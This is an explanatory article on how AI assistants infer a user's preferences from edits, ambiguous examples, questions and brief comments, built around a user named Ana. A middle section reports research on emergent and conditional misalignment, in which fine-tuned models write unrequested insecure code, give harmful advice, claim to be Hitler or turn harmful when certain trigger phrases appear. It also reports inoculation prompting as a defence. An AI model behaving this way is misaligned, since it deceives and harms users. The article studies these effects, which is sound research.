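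GPT-4o and human users edited very differently. GPT-4o's revised summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. GPT-4o also rewrote summaries that were already suitable, unless the researchers first had it decide whether a summary needed changes. Its style was more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made it easier to learn.

A system that treats unchanged text as approved can infer preferences the person doesn't have. In one case, the prompt told GPT-4o to infer preferences from the changes a user had "made (or not made)". A participant was preparing a summary for a children's programme that was supposed to be exciting and fun, and mostly shortened it. GPT-4o listed a "straightforward and factual tone" and a "lack of imagery or figurative language" among the participant's preferences, but the participant probably just hadn't bothered to add any imagery.

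This was a small study with an old model and simplified methods. Participants were writing for an assigned audience, so their edits are weak evidence of personal style. The researchers excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, 18 for taking under five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. Those 16 may have been lazy or may have thought the summary was fine, and a learning system faces the same ambiguity. Including them didn't change the conclusions.

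The usual assumption about edits is that people change what they dislike and leave what they accept. This is more or less true of a simulated user that carefully applies every preference. Tests with such users can show that a method is able to recover preferences from thorough edits, but they are poor evidence of how much editing the method would save Ana.

### Users who fix everything and users who fix a little

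In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra and colleagues tried to account for less thorough users by simulating two kinds of user with language models. The strong user applies every preference in each edit. The weak user wants the same final result but applies only a random few preferences at a time, for instance shortening an email today and fixing its greeting tomorrow.

In theory, the user's thoroughness matters most when the model is fine-tuned on the edited text. Let γ be the smallest chance, across all drafts, that the user's edit produces the ideal answer. Misra and colleagues prove that one round of editing leaves at most 1 − γ of the distance between the model's answers and the ideal ones. At most 10% remains if γ is 0.9, but up to 90% may remain if γ is 0.1. Their guarantee for fine-tuning includes this remainder, and more edits of the same kind don't reduce it.

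Training on preference pairs avoids this problem, since the edited text only has to be better than the draft. It relies on a different assumption:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that the user turns draft y into y′ for request x, and π\* gives the probability of each answer under the best model for that user. If the best model would write a short email four times as often as a long one, the user must turn the long one into the short one four times as often as the reverse. People who find cutting easier than writing, as many of Gröner and Chiou's participants apparently did, would break this rule and seem to want short texts much more than they do.

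In the third approach, a model learns to predict how much the user will edit a draft, and reinforcement learning then favours drafts with little predicted editing. According to the theory, this works best when the amount of editing is simple to predict and the original model already produces good answers often enough. Misra and colleagues didn't test this approach, because the version they analysed is hard to implement. It would be especially vulnerable to tired users, because a draft that Ana sends unread has no edits and would get the best possible score.

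They tested the other two approaches by training a small Llama model on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user. The strong user then edited 200 new drafts. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to draft length, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
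|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited text as target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, using the edited text as a target worked much better for summaries when the edits came from the strong user. With the weak user's edits, it was barely better than no training. Preference pairs did better than targets on both tasks with the weak user's edits. With the strong user's edits, preference pairs did better than targets on emails but made summaries worse than no training, perhaps partly because models trained on the pairs tended to repeat themselves.

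Adding the two losses together gave the best summaries but did poorly on emails when the edits came from the weak user. The last method tracks how much the user edits each trained model's drafts. It increasingly uses the model whose drafts need the least editing, but occasionally tries the others. It was close to the best method in all four settings, though never the best itself, which makes it useful when a developer doesn't know what kind of user to expect.

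The weak user is still an optimistic model of a person. It chooses at random which preferences to act on, so each one eventually shows up, and 10,000 edits are enough to reveal them all. The participants who left "understanding" in their letters weren't choosing at random. If they would have preferred their letters without the word but would never have noticed it, then γ is zero and no number of their edits would teach a model to leave it out.

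## Which rule does a model learn when several fit the examples?

At least 31 explanations fit Ana's edited reminder, but her assistant still has to write the next email. When examples fit several rules, a language model still responds, and its prior determines which rule it follows. Researchers can't look up that prior in the weights, so they measure it from the model's behavior.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tests which rule a model learns from deliberately ambiguous examples. In its prompts, every review labelled 1 was a favourable review of a film, and every review labelled 0 was an unfavourable review of a restaurant, so the label could stand for either the reviewer's opinion or the subject. A favourable restaurant review separates the two rules. If the model labels it 1, it is going by opinion,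 and if it labels it 0, it is going by subject.

The score for a feature h is the share of separating cases on which the model's answer f(x) matches it:

accuracy on h = (number of cases where f(x) = h(x)) / (number of cases)

The two features disagree on every test case, so their scores add up to 100%, and 50% means that the model has no preference.

### What GPT-3 preferred

Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3 on 1,200 separating cases, using prompts with 16 examples, eight for each label. One version, davinci, was trained only to predict text. The other, text-davinci-002, was also trained to follow instructions.

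Both models were much more likely to label reviews by the reviewer's opinion than by subject, length, capital letters, final punctuation mark or the presence of the word "food". On a set of online comments, where the label could stand for toxicity or for a feature such as the religion mentioned, neither model was clearly more likely to use one than the other.

In one test with pairs of sentences, the label could show either whether one sentence followed from the other or whether the text came from a government document or from fiction. Davinci went by the source of the text 88% of the time, and text-davinci-002 only 29%. Both models had the same kind of examples, so the difference must come from their earlier training. Si and colleagues suspect that text-davinci-002's instruction training had included similar tasks.

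They then tried to steer the models towards the less obvious feature in each pair, such as length or punctuation. They replaced 1 and 0 with meaningful words, added an instruction that named the feature, or put a short explanation after each example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark." They also replaced half of the examples with separating cases. The table shows how often each model then followed the intended feature.

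| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half of the examples are separating cases | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The last row is the most surprising because text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature only about half the time, even though eight of the 16 examples contradicted the obvious rule. A strict Bayesian learner choosing between the two features would have rejected that rule. Explaining the examples worked better for this model than replacing half of them with more informative ones.

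All of these methods worked best when the model already favored the intended feature or had no strong preference. They also worked better for some features than others. Labels that named the source of the text raised text-davinci-002's score for government documents and fiction from 29% to over 95%, but labels about length lowered its score for length from 27% to 23%. Length labels probably wouldn't have helped Ana, whose edit was largely about length.

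### People have priors too

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues had already compared people with models on puzzles of this kind in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022). Their test, AmbiBench, uses sentences like "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. The player has to answer X or Y, and the correct answer depends on one of these two features. AmbiBench has six such features, in three pairs.

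In one experiment, people and models saw one sentence for each letter and an instruction with the crucial word missing. People and many of the models scored about 50%, about what guessing would give. But when the answer depended on whether the sentence contained a "not", people were right every time, although nothing indicated that it mattered. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially noticeable to people. This prior helped them here because it happened to match the rule the researchers had chosen.

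When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on all but one of the tasks, and the largest instruction-trained models came close. In another experiment, people and models got up to 20 examples in which the two features varied separately, so the right one gradually became clear. text-davinci-002 did significantly better than people, but fell well short of an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples show which feature is right and makes no mistakes afterwards. Some of the people may have been tired or distracted, so the model's higher score is weak evidence that it was better at working out what somebody meant.

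Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous sets of examples from four of the tasks, then tested it on the other two. It improved enough to match text-davinci-002, and seemed to outperform it over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on sets in which only one feature varied brought no improvement. The model apparently learned to identify which feature the labels followed, even for features it hadn't been fine-tuned on.

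*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a similar effect for models that handle images. Fine-tuning on pictures with misleading associations made the models much better at resisting new ones. It also made them worse on ordinary pictures, a kind of side effect that AmbiBench didn't measure. Mixing ordinary pictures into the training data recovered much of that loss.

### Do newer models still do this?

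GPT-3 is long obsolete, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the two-feature test on models from 2025 or 2026. Related tests suggest that priors still matter.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes prompts that swap the labels, so that favourable texts are marked negative and unfavourable ones positive. Small models can't learn the swap and instead keep the labels' usual meanings. Larger models are better at it, according to earlier research that Si and colleagues cite.

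In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), 12 models played a version of the 2-4-6 task, a psychology puzzle in which the player sees an example that fits a hidden rule and proposes further examples to find the rule. Reasoning models generally did better than models trained only to follow instructions, but none came close to playing perfectly. The most successful models proposed examples that could prove their own guess wrong. When models lost, they had more often guessed rules about the surface of words than rules about their meaning.

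Being able to consider simple explanations doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tested whether models find the simplest hypothesis that explains a set of observations. Eight worked examples helped when they were as complex as the question, but simpler ones didn't help significantly.

### The same code in answer to a different request

In fine-tuning, what a model learns from an answer also depends on the request that came with it. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on answers to programming requests. In these answers, the assistant supplied code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

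They also trained models on the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither these models nor models trained on secure code became broadly misaligned.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training GPT-4o on the unrequested insecure code raised its rate of bad behaviour by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 points on a test of truthfulness and 13.4 points on a general test of alignment. The size of the effect varied widely between models, and those that had behaved better before the training tended to worsen more.

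Betley and colleagues suggested that the class request removes the need to assume bad intentions. An assistant that slips flaws into somebody's software looks malicious, but it is just being helpful if a teacher asked for the flawed code. The blanket was supposed to work the same way in the lamp demonstration, because it occupied the adult's hands and so explained why she used her head.

The class request gave only partial protection. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same class version. Its answers to ordinary questions were almost never misaligned, but 7.1% were misaligned when the questions included phrases like those in the training requests, such as "I'm preparing materials for my class". Asked about gender roles with such a phrase, one model said that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no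 misaligned answers with the same phrases. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the problem also depends on the model.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed harmful examples with good ones. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained something poisonous. The rest were safe and had no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The examples fitted the rule "poison the fish dishes", but the model had learned something closer to "be harmful when the sea comes up".

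### How far does a narrow lesson spread?

A model that learns to be curt from Ana's reminders might be curt only in reminders, in all her emails, or in everything it writes. Researchers disagree about what determines how widely a behavior spreads when the training data is harmful.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that what a model learns in fine-tuning spreads to requests that the original model already treats as similar to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the models' internal activity on the training requests and on 822 other prompts, and measured how far the activity for each prompt was from the average for the training requests. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts got more evil answers. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance and how evil its answers were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data,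 compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

They also found that training on answers written as code produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than training on the same content written as advice. This is probably because the test questions looked more like requests for advice.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, instead argue that models learn a character. They fine-tuned two models on answers that an evil character might give about health, careers or car maintenance. This made the models much more misaligned than training on merely wrong answers, which had almost no effect. Part of the difference may come from how they measured misalignment, since they counted an answer only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or clearly unethical.

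The two findings are compatible, since a model could learn a character and still show it mainly in familiar settings. Li and colleagues reject a complete change of character, because models they only prompted to be evil didn't show the same link with distance. Their measurements are noisy, though, because the language model that scored the answers agreed only moderately with people, with a correlation of about 0.6.

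On either account, which rule a model learns depends heavily on the original model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that they could use a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

Researchers can also build in a second feature by accident. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

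### Learning the capitals without the Spanish

The class experiment suggests that a developer could control what a model learns by choosing the request. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the trait they don't want the model to learn, and remove the instruction when people use the model.

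Their simplest test used short maths problems with every answer rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, so no training answer had one feature without the other. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits, which it also showed in unrelated conversations. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

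Tan and colleagues repeated this with 2,000 examples and a small Qwen model. They tested the model with a neutral instruction to be helpful and concise, which it hadn't seen in training.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral one | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always speak in capitals | 0% | 96% |

Without "Be concise" in the test instruction, the figure of 75% fell to 35%, so the result depended on a small change in wording.

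The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example of insecure code. The trained model still wrote insecure code, but it rarely misbehaved elsewhere. Adding only a statement that users often ask for code had no such effect. Tan and colleagues think the request in the class experiment worked the same way.

#### Explaining away

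This effect is usually called explaining away. Once one cause accounts for something, there is less reason to believe in another. If the instruction accounts for the Spanish, the training examples are no longer evidence that the model should speak Spanish in general.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express this with the probabilities that a model gives to an answer before training:

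log π₀(y | x, P_u) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ λ log c_u(x, y)

Here x is the request, y is the answer, and π₀ is the model before training. P_u is an instruction to show trait u, such as speaking Spanish. The score c_u(x, y) measures how clearly the answer shows that trait, and λ sets the score's weight. The left side is how much more probable the instruction makes the answer, on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose a model would normally answer in Spanish once in 1,000 times and, independently, in capitals once in 1,000 times. The probability of an answer with both traits is then one in a million, and the loss, −log p, is 13.8. The instruction makes Spanish almost certain, so the probability rises to one in 1,000 and the loss falls to 6.9. Because the instruction already produces the Spanish, training only has to make capitals more likely. When the developer removes the instruction, the model mostly stops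 answering in Spanish.

Bhalla and colleagues derive this from a formula that sums a separate term for each trait the training data favour. The formula assumes the traits are statistically independent, but real writing habits often aren't. They tested the idea by adding traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence to 5% of the training data for a small Llama model. Inoculation prompts substantially reduced the traits, though by different amounts.

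An instruction used in training can keep a trait from spreading to other instructions only if the model already links that instruction to the trait. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German answers. When those answers came with the ordinary instruction "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to speak German as Bob too. When they came with "You are Alice", it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob even though the German answers came with "You are Alice".

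Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a companion paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, recommend choosing the instruction that makes the untrained model show as much of the unwanted trait and as little of the wanted one as possible. Such an instruction can be hard to find. The instructions tested in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to bring out bad behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests, and they worked poorly for traits that are hard to produce by prompting at all. Somebody also has to notice and name the unwanted trait, so the method can't help with a habit in Ana's emails that nobody has spotted.

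### Leaks and side effects

Inoculation makes a model less likely to show a trait by default, but the model can still show it. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back in models trained on insecure code, and that the prompt "You write secure code" also did so to some degree.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked for its name in the format of the 90 answers, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most runs. But when given that instruction again, the model claimed to be Hitler almost every time, and some models also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The trait had become tied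 to the instruction's wording more than to its meaning.

Inventing a word for the purpose doesn't avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a "quarantine" token meant to confine bad behaviour to prompts containing it. The behaviour often returned when the prompt negated the token's instruction or used an English synonym instead. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts bring a trait back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced. The similarity between these states predicted a prompt's strength better than the similarity between the texts did.

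The leaks were smaller when the training answers came from the model itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using prompts that included an instruction to do so. When they later gave it other questions with the same instruction, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. The model didn't write Ana's emails either, so training on them may produce larger leaks.

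Inoculation can also weaken the trait a developer wants to keep. The instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, for reasons Tan and colleagues couldn't identify. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares adding the instruction to every example with adding it to only some and giving the rest a neutral prompt. On average across six tests, the selective version preserved more of the wanted trait and leaked less of the unwanted one. But it leaked more of the unwanted trait in a test on poetic style, and preserved less of the wanted trait in one on harmful financial advice.

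### From thousands of examples to five

Most of these results come from far more data than one person would provide. Tan and colleagues used 2,000 examples to teach Qwen about Spanish and capitals, and 6,000 examples of insecure code in one of their experiments. The 90 answers about Hitler came with 3,000 others, and the model trained on all of them seven times. Si and colleagues used only 16 examples and Tamkin and colleagues up to 20, but they used old models and had them produce labels, which is much simpler than writing an email.

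The researchers also created the ambiguity themselves by choosing two features and making them agree perfectly, and they knew which one they wanted the model to learn. Ana's emails contain many features that agree only some of the time, and nobody has listed them.

A model's prior probably matters at least as much with five emails as with 5,000, because more rules fit fewer examples. The request might also change what a model learns from those five emails, but this is more of a guess. If Ana's assistant trained on her eight-word email with the request "Remind Sam, who is busy and has already had two long emails about this", the circumstances might explain her brevity, and the assistant might still write a warm condolence note to Maria. None of these experiments tested this with a handful of one person's emails.

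## What can be added to the examples to make the intention clear?

Ana could send her assistant a second edit, answer a question about the first, type a few words beside it, or explain why she made it. Each would give the assistant information that the eight-word email to Sam lacks, but would take some of her time.

### Examples that leave only one explanation

Another edited reminder to Sam wouldn't help, because a new example is useful only if some of the explanations of the first edit fail to fit it. Theorists call a set of examples that fits exactly one hypothesis a teaching set, and they call the size of the smallest such set the teaching dimension:

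TD(h) = min |D|, over all sets of examples D that only h fits

Here h is the intended hypothesis and |D| is the number of examples in the set. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) gives this definition and sets the teaching dimension to infinity if no such set exists. That happens when a rival hypothesis agrees with h on every possible example, such as the hypothesis that Leo hates the sea and always picks the road he likes least.

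Otherwise each well-designed example removes at least one rival, as *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) points out, so Ana would never need more examples than there are explanations. She would usually need far fewer. Suppose she wants only two of the five changes, removing pleasantries and removing hedging, and always makes every change she wants. She could start with a draft that has a greeting, a pleasantry, a plain statement and a sign-off, and cut only the pleasantry. She must have wanted that cut, because it can't be a side effect of another change, and she can't have wanted to lose the rest. That leaves two of the 31 explanations, which differ only in whether she also wants hedging removed. If she then removes only the hedging from a second draft, one explanation is left.

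Well-chosen examples can also replace many random ones. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes a case in which two examples are always enough, however precise the learner has to be. A cut-off on length works this way. Suppose Ana shortens every email over 40 words. A learner that sees random drafts will narrow down the limit slowly, but one that sees her leave a 40-word draft alone and trim a 41-word draft learns it exactly.

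In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) look for the fewest demonstrations that specify a reward function. They show that this is a version of the set cover problem. Each demonstration rules out some rival reward functions, and the task is to find the smallest collection that rules out all of them. Finding the exact answer can take too long, but a program can usually get close by repeatedly adding whichever demonstration rules out the most remaining rivals.

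Ana's assistant has two obvious readings to separate: she may dislike stock phrases everywhere, or she may just be on curt terms with Sam. One further draft would do it, addressed to a colleague she hardly knows:

> Hi Priya, I hope you're well. I just wanted to check whether the invoice might be ready by Monday. Best wishes, Ana

If Ana cuts this to "Priya, is the invoice ready for Monday? Ana", her edit to the first email wasn't about Sam. If she sends it unchanged, the edit probably was about him. The condolence note to Maria also separates the two readings, but it would make a worse example because, if Ana left it alone, the assistant couldn't tell whether the recipient or the occasion was the reason.

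#### Two good examples against eight poor ones

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, tested how much the choice of examples matters to a language model. In their illustration, a model is shown Japan paired with Tokyo and France with Paris, then has to answer for the USA. The answer could be Washington, if the rule is capitals, or New York, if it is largest cities. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out capitals.

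In their experiment, two Qwen models had to name either the sport that the researchers had assigned to a country or a person associated with a company. For each task, the researchers built two pools of ten examples. The "ambiguous" examples fitted several rules, while the "identifying" examples pointed to a single rule. In the sport task, the identifying examples used distinctive national sports. The test questions were the same for both pools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with two, four and eight examples in the prompt.

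| Task and model | Ambiguous: 2 | 4 | 8 | Identifying: 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, 30 billion parameters | 12.2 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 41.0 | 55.9 |
| Sport, 235 billion parameters | 26.5 | 26.7 | 20.2 | 42.1 | 54.2 | 60.2 |
| Person, 30 billion parameters | 73.5 | 77.5 | 82.0 | 90.8 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| Person, 235 billion parameters | 71.3 | 70.8 | 64.8 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 84.5 |

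In every row, two identifying examples did better than eight ambiguous ones, though only just in the first. Tong and colleagues say that the advantage generally grew with the number of examples, but it grew only for sports and stayed the same or shrank slightly for people. The answers were single facts that were probably in the models' training data, so the examples only had to show which fact to retrieve. With an email style, there is no ready-made answer to retrieve.

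Choosing good examples requires some idea of what the learner might get wrong. Ho and colleagues found that people choose more informative demonstrations when they are trying to teach, but Ana is trying to get a report from Sam. The assistant is in a better position than Ana to notice that it can't tell which of two readings she intends.

### Asking the person

A question can cover a case that hasn't come up in Ana's work and may not for months. It also interrupts her, so it should be worth asking. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement it is expected to make to the result:

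V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question and o is the answer. U(y) is how much the user would value the result y, and E is an average over what the assistant doesn't know. The first term is how well the assistant can expect to do after hearing the answer, and the second is how well it can expect to do without asking.

Suppose the assistant thinks the two readings of Ana's edit are equally likely, and an email is worth 1 to her if it's in the style she wants and 0 otherwise. If the assistant writes to Priya without asking, its best guess is worth 0.5 on average. If it asks first, it can get the email right, which is worth 1, so asking adds 0.5. When the next email is another reminder to Sam, both readings lead to the same text, so asking adds nothing.

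Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model could conduct this kind of interview. They had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some of the 388 participants instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements of new cases. Its predictions were better after interviews than after written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven when the team also counted how quickly the predictions improved. Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less.

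The interviews also had an advantage that the averages don't show. A concrete case could reveal that a person's written rule didn't match their own judgment. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

#### How many questions it takes

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining explanations, so finding the right one among 31 can take five questions. If the explanations also include when each change applies, there are 242 of them, and finding the right one can take eight questions. Both figures assume perfect questions and answers.

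Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, tested how few questions a system can manage with in practice. Their method, UserAlign, starts with a pool of 20 texts or 40 images that answer the user's request. It then works like this:

1. Represent each answer as a list of numbers, and the user's taste as a list of weights on those numbers.
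2. Find the answer that best fits the user's choices so far.
3. Look for the strongest challenger, which is the answer that could beat it by the most under some set of weights not yet ruled out.
4. Ask the user to choose between the two, and discard every set of weights that contradicts the choice.
5. Stop when no challenger could be better by more than a set margin.

The team tested the method with 960 people, who answered a fixed number of questions. Half of them followed their own tastes, and the table shows how often they preferred the chosen answer to the model's default. The questions in the comparison method were about random pairs.

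| Request | Questions asked | UserAlign | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food suggestion | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food suggestion | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Image | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Image | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

Answers drawn from the pool at random won about 43% of the time, so even a few questions about random pairs helped a lot. Choosing the pairs carefully made a clear difference for food after ten questions, but for images the differences were within the margin of error. The other half of the participants played an assigned character, and UserAlign did better with them, reaching 89.2% for food and 90.0% for images.

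In tests with language models as the users, UserAlign asked about 20 questions for text and 49 for images before stopping on its own. It needs fewer questions because it treats every choice as final. A version that allowed for mistaken choices reached the limit of 199 questions without stopping, and its win rates were lower. But the simulated users were very consistent. A real person's single wrong click could permanently rule out their own taste, just as one stray headline made the strict copywriter rule out the right hypothesis.

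A session took about seven and a half minutes, which is a long time to spend on one dinner suggestion. UserAlign treats each request separately, so the next suggestion would need a new round of questions. Pădurean and colleagues suggest using a person's earlier answers to shorten later sessions, and an assistant like Ana's would have to do this.

Comparisons are also tiring. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a paper on assistive robots for people with paralysis, had participants watch videos of a robot and give feedback in different ways. They completed only about 41 pairwise comparisons in 30 minutes and became severely fatigued. Describing what they wanted in their own words was less demanding on every scale the researchers used.

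#### Asking about what the examples left out

One way to save questions is to work out what the demonstrations have already settled. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee. The person carefully keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to people. The robot sorts the features of the task into three groups and treats each differently:

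- It keeps what it learned about features that the person handled consistently, such as the distance to the laptop.
- It discards what it learned about relevant features that the person handled inconsistently, such as the distance to people.
- It assumes that features which a language model judges irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple on the table, don't matter.

The robot then shows the person two movements and asks which is better. Because it is uncertain only about the second group of features, the most informative pairs differ in exactly those features. The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on those.

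In simulation, this way of setting the prior improved results by up to 30.8% over standard preference learning, and helped most when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the new prior and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. But the method depends on the language model to judge relevance. Somebody may move a mug at varying distances from an apple because they forgot about it or because they don't care, and the movements look the same in both cases.

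For Ana, the equivalent would be to ask about other people instead of whether she likes short reminders to Sam. She could answer "Should I also cut the pleasantries when you write to someone you don't know well?" in a second.

M R and colleagues trained a model to find such questions itself. They took very detailed descriptions of images, removed some of the details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the model asked. They rewarded the model for the share of the missing details it recovered, so it learned to ask about things people care about but tend to leave out. The type of wood in the table, for instance, hardly matters in a picture of a family at breakfast unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

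The team then compared the trained model with the original one in 456 sessions with 76 people. With the trained model, people got closer to the images they were trying to reproduce, in less time and after answering fewer questions. However, they were working from a reference image and could look up every answer, whereas Ana may not know how she wants to write to Priya until she sees a draft.

### A few words beside the example

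If a person can say something while giving the example, the system may not have to ask. An example shows what to do but leaves open which parts of it matter, and even a vague instruction can help fill that gap. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) describes a person who guides a robot arm along a curved path while it carries a mug of coffee. The path could mean that the arm should stay close to the person, avoid the laptop, or simply move in curves. The person also says "Stay away", which could refer to the laptop, the table or the person, but the path moves away from only the laptop. Together, the instruction and the path show that the arm should keep its distance from the laptop.

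The method first gives a language model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and prompts it to explain the difference between the paths. The shortest path corresponds to the assistant's draft and the demonstration to Ana's edit, so the robot has created its own matched pair. A language model then selects which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the clarified instruction. For "Stay away from the laptop", those are the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop.

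The robot then learns a reward function by inverse reinforcement learning, with an extra term in the loss:

L_mask(θ) = E[ Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r_θ(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r_θ(s | ℓ)| ]

Here ℓ is the instruction, s is the scene at one moment on the path, and r_θ(s | ℓ) is the reward that the model, with weights θ, gives that scene. m_j is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same scene with random noise added to number j. E averages over the training examples. Suppose the person's position doesn't matter, but shifting it changes the reward from 2.0 to 1.4. That adds 0.6 to this term, so training will push the model to ignore the person's position. Numbers that matter add nothing to it. The full loss is the ordinary one plus λ times this term, where λ sets how much it counts.

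A simpler approach is to replace the irrelevant numbers with zeros. Hwang and colleagues tried this and found that it worked badly when the language model made a mistake, because the robot had no way to recover the missing information. With the extra loss, the robot can still use a wrongly excluded number if the demonstrations strongly support it.

They tested the method on simulated people who cared about up to five features, such as the distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug. Each feature could be something to seek, something to avoid or irrelevant, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, counted the same way as Ana's explanations. After learning from a sample of these preferences, the robot predicted which of two new paths a simulated person would prefer. It did up to 15% better than an earlier method that simply took the instruction as another input, and matched that method's performance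 with up to 4.7 times less data.

In a separate test, the team made the instructions vague by leaving out either the object ("Stay close") or everything except the object ("Table"). The language model's clarified instructions matched the intended meaning only 76.4% of the time, even though the test involved just three objects and one preference at a time.

For the test on a real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The method again predicted preferences better than the earlier one. When it chose paths for preferences it hadn't trained on, the shortfall from the best available path was 44.8% smaller with the language model's judgements of relevance and 59.4% smaller with perfect judgements. A new user could benefit from this training by giving only a short instruction, but the experts had to provide the 1,200 demonstrations first.

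Ana could do the same by typing "too much padding" next to her edit. The edit shows that "padding" includes "I hope you're well". It doesn't show whether she minded the statement becoming a question, but the comment suggests that this wasn't why she made the edit. "Too much padding *for Sam*" would also show that her objection is specific to Sam, which isn't clear from the edit or the shorter comment.

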